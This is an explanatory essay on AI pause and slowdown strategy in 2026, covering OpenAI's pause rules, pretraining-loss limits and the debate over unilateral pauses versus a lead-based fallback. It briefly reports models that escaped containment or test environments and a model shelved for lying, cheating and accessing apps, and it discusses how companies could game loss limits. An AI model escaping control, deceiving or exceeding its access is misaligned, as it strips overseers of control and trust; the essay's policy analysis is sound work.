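The automatic stop deals with alarms that nobody answers. The August rules are better suited to cases where a manager acknowledges an alarm and decides to carry on. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Any such rule also depends on working equipment, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch failed in the September incident.

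Under these rules, the head of safety can block a training run alone, a power that OpenAI's Superalignment team never had. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company also controlled the hold on its largest run, which was to last until researchers had "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI did not specify how much evidence it needed, and it alone judged whether it had enough. Outside organisations helped to test GPT-6.1 Astra, but they could only advise. The shelving of that model shows that OpenAI will sometimes decide against its own commercial interest, but not how many doubtful models or runs it has let through.

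### A common limit for all laboratories

OpenAI continued to compete throughout this period. It released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same week that it announced the September pause (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Its main rival, Anthropic, was dealing with similar trouble. After its models got out of test environments run by outside partners, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. Each company made these decisions separately, with no assurance that the other would wait.

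OpenAI had called for coordination before the July incident. Altman and Pachocki supported slowing frontier development when needed, in a statement that also announced that OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher. The Decoder considered the statement somewhat awkward beside the company's other goals. By September the company was more specific about the order of work. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers who could not meet certain safety standards without slowing capability growth should put the standards first. He also asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability. This position differs from OpenAI's 2023 claim that separating safety from capabilities was a "false dichotomy", since a company can put one ahead of the other only if it can tell them apart.

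Altman also told staff in September that OpenAI might agree with its rivals to slow down voluntarily. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published a new essay calling for laws to slow frontier AI, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as the industry became more confident in its safety, security and alignment methods. A company whose model crossed a capability threshold would have to show that its safeguards matched the model's capabilities.

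This is gated development for a whole industry, and its main advantage is that careful companies would not lose ground to careless ones. Altman and Brockman said that the September pause had been a real competitive disadvantage. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, noted that their plan had less detail than Amodei's, did not mention governments and did not explain how anyone would enforce it. Enforcement matters because a voluntary limit is least likely to restrain the developers who gain most by ignoring it.

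The two executives also argued that people could be unable to control even a fully aligned AI if it were too far beyond their understanding. If they are right, justifying a higher limit would require progress both in alignment and in understanding what such systems do. The proposal does not separate these two conditions, though a laboratory might meet one long before the other.

OpenAI's pauses came after things had gone wrong, whereas Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted its six-week delay in pretraining a new model. Thresholds agreed in advance could make pauses depend less on accidents, as long as everyone can measure when a model has reached them.

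### Pretraining loss as a measure of capability

In November, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss to set some of these limits. During pretraining, a model predicts each successive token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gives the correct token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, so the higher that probability, the lower the loss. The model's overall loss is its average loss per token on a large text it has never seen. Researchers often express this as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

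Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its average loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. A laboratory can measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, and so before the model becomes the kind of agent that caused OpenAI's incidents. Perplexity also falls when researchers find more efficient training methods, and a limit on compute alone would not account for those improvements.

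OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. The two weeks for which OpenAI paused reinforcement learning therefore correspond to about 14 weeks of pretraining progress at the old rate.

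How long this pace will last is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed this and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up and should fade. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts Ord's explanation and expects progress to keep accelerating. Even if gw is right, safety researchers had to cope with several years' worth of pretraining gains in a few months.

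Pretraining loss captures only part of a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar losses, although they came almost three years apart. A limit on loss set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have prevented very little of what OpenAI achieved before 2026.

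Such a limit could also push companies in a dangerous direction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which is also falling. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. OpenAI had to pause that stage of training in August. A limit on pretraining would therefore need to be paired with a limit on the training that follows it.

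The other problem is that research would continue under the limit. Suppose that during a one-year freeze a company discovers training methods worth eight months of normal progress. When the freeze ends, it can jump ahead by those eight months almost at once, so the freeze delays the next level of capability by about four months. Safety researchers get a full year with the existing models, but then much less time to adapt to the new one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a freeze is harmful only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

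Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, give the example of a very capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It would give any token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite and it would score as badly as possible on this measure. An auditor would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Sometimes it could be unclear whether a company was cheating, for instance if it had good technical reasons for changing how it divides text into tokens.

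The measurements published so far cannot settle such disputes. OpenAI tested its models on its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and companies divide text differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the frontier companies. They would support even the simplest form of Pachocki's limit if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, but his proposal does not name one.

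## Stopping alone or using a lead

Nobody has yet imposed the industry-wide limits that OpenAI and Anthropic called for in late 2026. A laboratory that thinks development is going too fast can stop alone and hope that its rivals follow, or it can stay ahead and use its lead for alignment work shortly before its models become too dangerous. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) defended keeping the lead rather than SURA, which stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". The debate it started was still going on in December.

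### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A is a global pause on AI development, ideally for decades. People would use the time to work on alignment or on enhancing human intelligence, or they would make the pause permanent. Plan C applies if the world fails to agree on a pause. The companies that take alignment most seriously pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next company lasts, and "burn the lead" on alignment research. Just before the others overtake them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned.

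Plan C is a version of lead-then-align that several companies can join. They pause as late as possible so that models just short of superintelligence can help with the alignment research. Alexander calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if nobody can get a global pause in time.

Alexander takes his letter labels from the AI Futures Project. The labels probably go back to Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 post on misalignment risk, since Greenblatt also co-wrote the project's *AI 2040*. In the 2025 post, the letters rank plans by the amount of political will they require.

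| Plan | Who has to cooperate | What safety researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of compute |

Alexander's Plan C combines Greenblatt's Plans B and C with part of his Plan D, so it covers anything from three years of government-backed work to a few weeks inside one company. If alignment takes 18 months, Greenblatt's Plan B might be enough, but his Plan C would work only if AI greatly sped up the research. People who disagree about whether the fallback is hopeless or promising may have different versions in mind.

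In *AI 2040*, Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Alexander supports the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a minimum standard and argues that anyone who proposes an AI policy should be able to explain where that policy leads and whether the result is at least as good as Plan A's.

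### The case against stopping alone

Alexander wants people to work for Plan A and prepare for Plan C in case it fails. Until about 2023, he writes, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT alarmed the public, they rightly put more effort into Plan A, but he thinks they have now gone too far. He attributes three demands to SURA:

- Safety-minded companies must stop, even if they expect their rivals to continue.
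- Employees who share these concerns should quit, including those who work on alignment.
- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries race on.

His main objection is that the two plans need different things. Plan A needs an informed public, educated politicians and technology for verifying a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies with a long lead, good alignment teams and the will to use both when the time comes. Companies that stop now give up the lead, and employees who quit break up the teams.

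We can use invented numbers to show when this objection succeeds. Suppose humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving advanced AI if there is a global pause. Without one, the chance is 40 per cent if careful companies are in front and 20 per cent if they have stopped. If a global pause is 20 per cent likely and careful companies stay in front, the overall chance of survival is 50 per cent. If those companies stopped, they would have to raise the likelihood of a pause from 20 to 43 per cent to keep the overall chance of survival from falling. But if having careful companies in front gives only a 25 per cent chance of survival without a pause, they would have to raise the likelihood of a pause to just 26 per cent. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so people who agree on the logic can still reach opposite conclusions.

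In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, so companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. Decker expects that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If that is right, it weakens the case for stopping today, but it also leaves time to negotiate a pause.

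The demand that alignment researchers quit is the weakest part of SURA as Alexander describes it. In the margin model with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, a laboratory at speed 3 loses half a unit of safety margin a year. If enough capability researchers leave to reduce its speed to 2, the loss stops. If alignment researchers leave instead and *a* falls to 0.5, the loss doubles. The model omits the publicity that resignations attract. Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI publicized the Superalignment team's shortage of compute, but OpenAI disbanded the team anyway.

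### How much work fits into a lead

Suppose a laboratory leads by nine months, and alignment would take 24 months at today's speed of research. If AI triples that speed, the work takes eight months and the laboratory finishes in time. If AI only doubles it, the work takes 12 months, and a rival catches up when a quarter of it is left to do. To finish within its lead, the laboratory needs research to go about 2.7 times as fast as it does today.

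This assumes that the rival keeps moving at its old pace. But the rival may speed up by using its own AI systems for research, hiring people who want to keep building, or training its models on the leader's outputs. The table shows what happens if it speeds up while the leader pauses.

| Rival's speed | Months until it catches up | Necessary speed-up in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 | 2.7 times |
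| 1.25 times | 7.2 | 3.3 times |
| 1.5 times | 6 | 4 times |
| 2 times | 4.5 | 5.3 times |

The plan that relied on a threefold speed-up would fail if a rival went only a quarter faster. No speed-up would be enough if ten of the 24 months depended on human judgement.

Real leads seem to be shorter than nine months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critic infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it is following such a plan, in which it races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pauses to work on alignment, and then completes development in the hope of a "pivotal act", a single action that makes the world lastingly safer. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use. However, CA23 credits the strategy as one of very few fully worked-out plans and accepts that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy.

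Companies that pause together have more time than a company that pauses alone. A commenter under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) compared scores on Epoch AI's capability index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, scored 162, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April. This puts China about six months behind, at least for released models. Abu Baker concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow down for about a month without an international agreement and still be ahead of China.

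If alignment requires 24 months of work, a company with one month to itself would need research to go 24 times as fast, while a group with six months would need it to go four times as fast. The best argument for Alexander's fallback therefore supports cooperation among companies but gives little support to a single company that hopes to use its lead alone.

Even 24 months may be too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The project does not think developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research. If alignment would take ten years at today's speed, a six-month lead is enough only if AI makes the research 20 times as fast.

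### Irving's conditional pause

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of stopping alone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he describes a frontier company that announces it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps small-scale capability research too. The company moves staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off, and it resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

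The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects. Such a definition disrupts other work less and is much easier to write than one that suits several companies. Later, the company can work with rivals and governments to adapt and strengthen it.

Irving doesn't think it is easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause now, although the promise requires nothing until others act. A company that has made such a promise must judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals are really pausing, and they may have reasons to mislead it. Companies seldom act on evidence of that kind. Under Irving's own plan, the company must also judge whether its rivals have followed, but it has already stopped by then, so doubt is more likely to prolong the pause than to prevent it.

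A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose's contribution to the 2023 debate, objects that a unilateral halt is not credible without assurances and gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. Irving's plan limits that advantage by letting the company resume, but a failed attempt still uses up part of the lead.

In the earlier example, suppose the laboratory tries a one-month pause and does a month of alignment work at today's speed. If nobody follows, it has eight months of lead and 23 months of work left, which it could still finish in 7.7 months at triple the research speed. After a two-month pause, it would have seven months of lead and 22 months of work left, which would take 7.3 months, slightly too long. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can therefore try one brief pause and still have time for the fallback. A laboratory less than a month ahead would fall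 behind during the attempt, but it would have much less to lose because its lead was already too short for the fallback.

What the company stops matters as much as how long it stops. The AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's disclosed six-week delay to a pretraining run. Other research continued, and the project estimated that the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. The project also modelled "waiting periods", during which a company may not use a new model to improve its successors.

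| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei recommends by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the waiting periods stay in force as AI research speeds up. They suggest that Irving's stricter version, which also stops small-scale capability research, would achieve far more than a halt to large training runs alone. With either version, outsiders would need to check what the reassigned staff were doing, because work on products can make models more capable.

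Lifland and his colleagues recommend a similar sequence for a whole country. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. The United States would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing to China.

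### Does the fallback amount to racing?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks Alexander's fallback is still a race, though described more gently. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), he compares it with an American entrepreneur's openly nationalistic argument for acceleration. Although Alexander's argument is careful and reluctant where the entrepreneur's is domineering, Buterin says they "amount to basically the exact same thing". Both start from the belief that powerful AI is dangerous and that "we are the good guys", and conclude that the good side should develop it first.

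Buterin's objection is moral as well as practical. In the 2010s Alexander argued for "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for both sides. Buterin sees trying to win the AI race as a symmetric weapon, because a company in another country can also believe it is the responsible one and use the same reasoning to go faster. He would rather people act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He claims only medium confidence in all of this.

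In practice, speeding up to protect a lead can shorten it. Suppose a laboratory with a nine-month lead speeds up by a quarter, and its rival responds by speeding up just as much. The capability gap stays the same, but the rival can now cover it in 7.2 months. Both have moved closer to dangerous AI, and the leader has less time for alignment.

Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he sees no reason for the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. He considers American party politics vicious but supports Democrats as the lesser of two evils. He considers war evil but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

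Pace answers with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, so another group arms itself to do it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the other group or arrest it too. In another, an AI safety company decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

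Alexander's comparisons mostly leave out the possibility that the better side causes the disaster by accident. A misaligned model built by well-meaning people might escape their control, unlike a vote for the lesser evil. Pace's comparisons include that danger, but the government in them can arrest both groups, whereas a company that stops has no power over the one that continues. Pace's comparisons are therefore more useful to a government deciding how to treat AI companies than to a company whose government will not act.

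Buterin is right about how the plan would look from outside. Alexander himself says Plan C benefits from the careful companies being as far ahead as possible, so until they pause they behave much like any other company in a race. They differ only at the end, when continuing is most profitable and stopping is hardest. A company could make its intention easier to check by announcing in advance what would trigger its pause. Anthropic did something like that in 2023 but removed the promise before its models reached the higher levels.

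### Mowshowitz's case for stopping

In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz starts from the presumption that people who are helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell others to stop too. He writes that they need "a damn good reason" to carry on (Mowshowitz, 2026).

He agrees with Alexander that the world may well have to rely on something like Plan C, and considers this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that humanity as a whole should prepare for both plans, but denies that every person or company must. One group can campaign for a pause while another improves alignment methods, and he thinks many actions that Alexander sees as a choice between the plans help both, though not equally.

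Mowshowitz accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage the fallback, but on balance he expects reasonable forms to improve even Plan C's chances. He thinks people who leave major laboratories and raise the alarm obviously have an effect, and he argues that advancing capabilities uses up time that safety researchers need. He is unsure whether alignment is feasible under Plan C, and he says superintelligence could end in disaster even if researchers solve alignment. He also thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears, since both want a global pause.

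The argument about time depends on how far ahead a company is. If a company with a one-month lead stops and nobody else changes course, it delays the frontier by about a month. A company in third place may hardly delay it at all. Stopping alone therefore has to work mainly by persuading others, through publicity, pressure on governments or an offer like Irving's. Mowshowitz's moral presumption doesn't depend on this calculation, but a company that wants its sacrifice to reduce the danger should plan from the start to persuade others.

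### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith's account of restraint is compatible with either side of the dispute. He argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) that safety progress takes time, and that developers who don't have enough time before the next generation of AI will fail, even if AI does most of the alignment research. In his view, people who admit that survival might require a slowdown but oppose any restraint are in effect planning to die if a slowdown does prove necessary.

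Carlsmith puts most weight on "building the brakes", or making sure that people could restrain development if the evidence of danger became stronger. This should arguably come before choosing between Plans A and C, because both need a developer that can stop. A company can prepare by deciding who may halt research, what would count as a halt and what its staff would do instead.

International restraint is harder. Governments can track chips, since frontier AI needs huge numbers of them and they come from a very specific supply chain, but algorithmic improvements are much harder to detect. Suppose a treaty limits secret projects to 1 per cent of the compute needed for a dangerous model. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, that 1 per cent will be enough after a little over four years.

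Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts all further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves another step once it is safe enough. Green-lighting several countries' projects would require a shared way to evaluate them, and he doubts countries could set one up without revealing algorithms and other secrets to each other. Restraint could also concentrate power, cause a political backlash or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

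A company that stops alone avoids several of these problems, because its managers can see its own research and it does not have to share secrets with anyone. However, its decision to stop does not restrain other companies.

Some participants in the 2023 debate hoped to get around this with a short, late "surgical pause". Developers would stop when models were strong enough to help alignment researchers but not yet too dangerous, and resume before rivals caught up. Alexander's fallback is a surgical pause by a group of companies. Irving's pause could begin at any time, and its length depends on what rivals do.

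Good timing is hard because the company has to predict both when its own models will become dangerous and when its rivals will overtake it. If AI research is going twice as fast as before, a one-month error makes as much difference to capability as a two-month error used to. Stopping too late could be fatal, and the company may lose little by stopping somewhat early. In Gan's simulation, even the best-timed pause did only slightly better than an immediate one.

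### Does a pause store up computing power?

Critics of pauses often warn of an "overhang". Laboratories could jump to much stronger models once a pause ended, as they could after a freeze on pretraining, because chip factories would have kept working. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests a milder version, in which progress may partly catch up with its old trend, so that powerful AI arrives later but the crucial last stretch before it is shorter.

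Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every six months, and laboratories normally train a stronger model after each doubling. During a one-year pause, the supply quadruples. Laboratories could then skip one level of capability and soon reach the next, which they would have reached by then without a pause. Safety researchers would get no time to study models at the skipped level.

This assumes that investors keep buying chips at the same rate even when nobody may use them to train stronger models. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues instead that AI's rapid progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" in which only the slow general improvement of computers continued. If the supply of compute grew 1.4-fold in the year instead of fourfold, laboratories would end the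 pause only half a level higher than they began it. Even if the old growth rate returned at once, they would need another nine months to reach the level in the example.

wolajacy offers this as a reason not to pause, because never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that humanity would fail to restart for an extremely long time, and that stopping too little is a far greater danger than stopping too much. Whoever is right, the two objections to a pause weaken each other. A pause that ruins the market for chips stores up little compute, and one that stores up a lot has left the market intact.

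Unused chip time also cannot be saved for later, so only the chips themselves are left over after a pause. During the pause, a laboratory can use them for safety research, as in Gan's learn-then-replay plan. When the pause ends, developers could agree to move up one level at a time and study each new model before training the next. That would remove the sudden jump, but it would require the kind of approval process that Carlsmith finds difficult to arrange between countries.

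If one company stops alone, the greater danger comes when it resumes. If it has failed to get others to pause, it may rush to catch up and shorten its safety tests. It could reduce this risk by deciding in advance how fast it will resume. An industry-wide overhang is less of a worry, because the company's rivals keep using their chips.

### Attempts to coordinate

Alexander's first two choices and Irving's hope all depend on other developers joining in. In one attempt at coordination, 1,386 employees signed a statement in July 2026. Staff can pressure managers this way, but they cannot commit a company to anything.

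In September, on the day Amodei published his three-step plan, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that the industry should pace itself, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had spoken against the idea two days earlier. Parekh, a technology commentator who sides with Huang, reports that neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal. The US government had shown in June that it could intervene when, by Parekh's account, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days.

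On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Under competition law, agreements between rivals to limit what they offer customers are generally suspect, whatever the motive. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November, most of the experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

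This obstacle affects the two strategies differently. Alexander's fallback requires competitors to agree on when to stop and for how long, which is the kind of arrangement the subscribers complained about. A company that stops alone needs no such agreement, but if it announces that it will resume unless its rivals stop too, plaintiffs could portray the announcement as an offer. A law requiring every company to slow down would largely avoid the problem.

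No American waiver or law would bind Chinese companies, and Beijing has so far declined to slow down. Alexander's fallback may give it another reason to refuse if American companies say they are widening their lead so that they can release superintelligence first. Lifland's proposal to pause before negotiating would make an American offer to slow down more believable. If their lead is still about six months, American companies could pause for a month to see whether Beijing changes its answer, and still be ahead if it does not.
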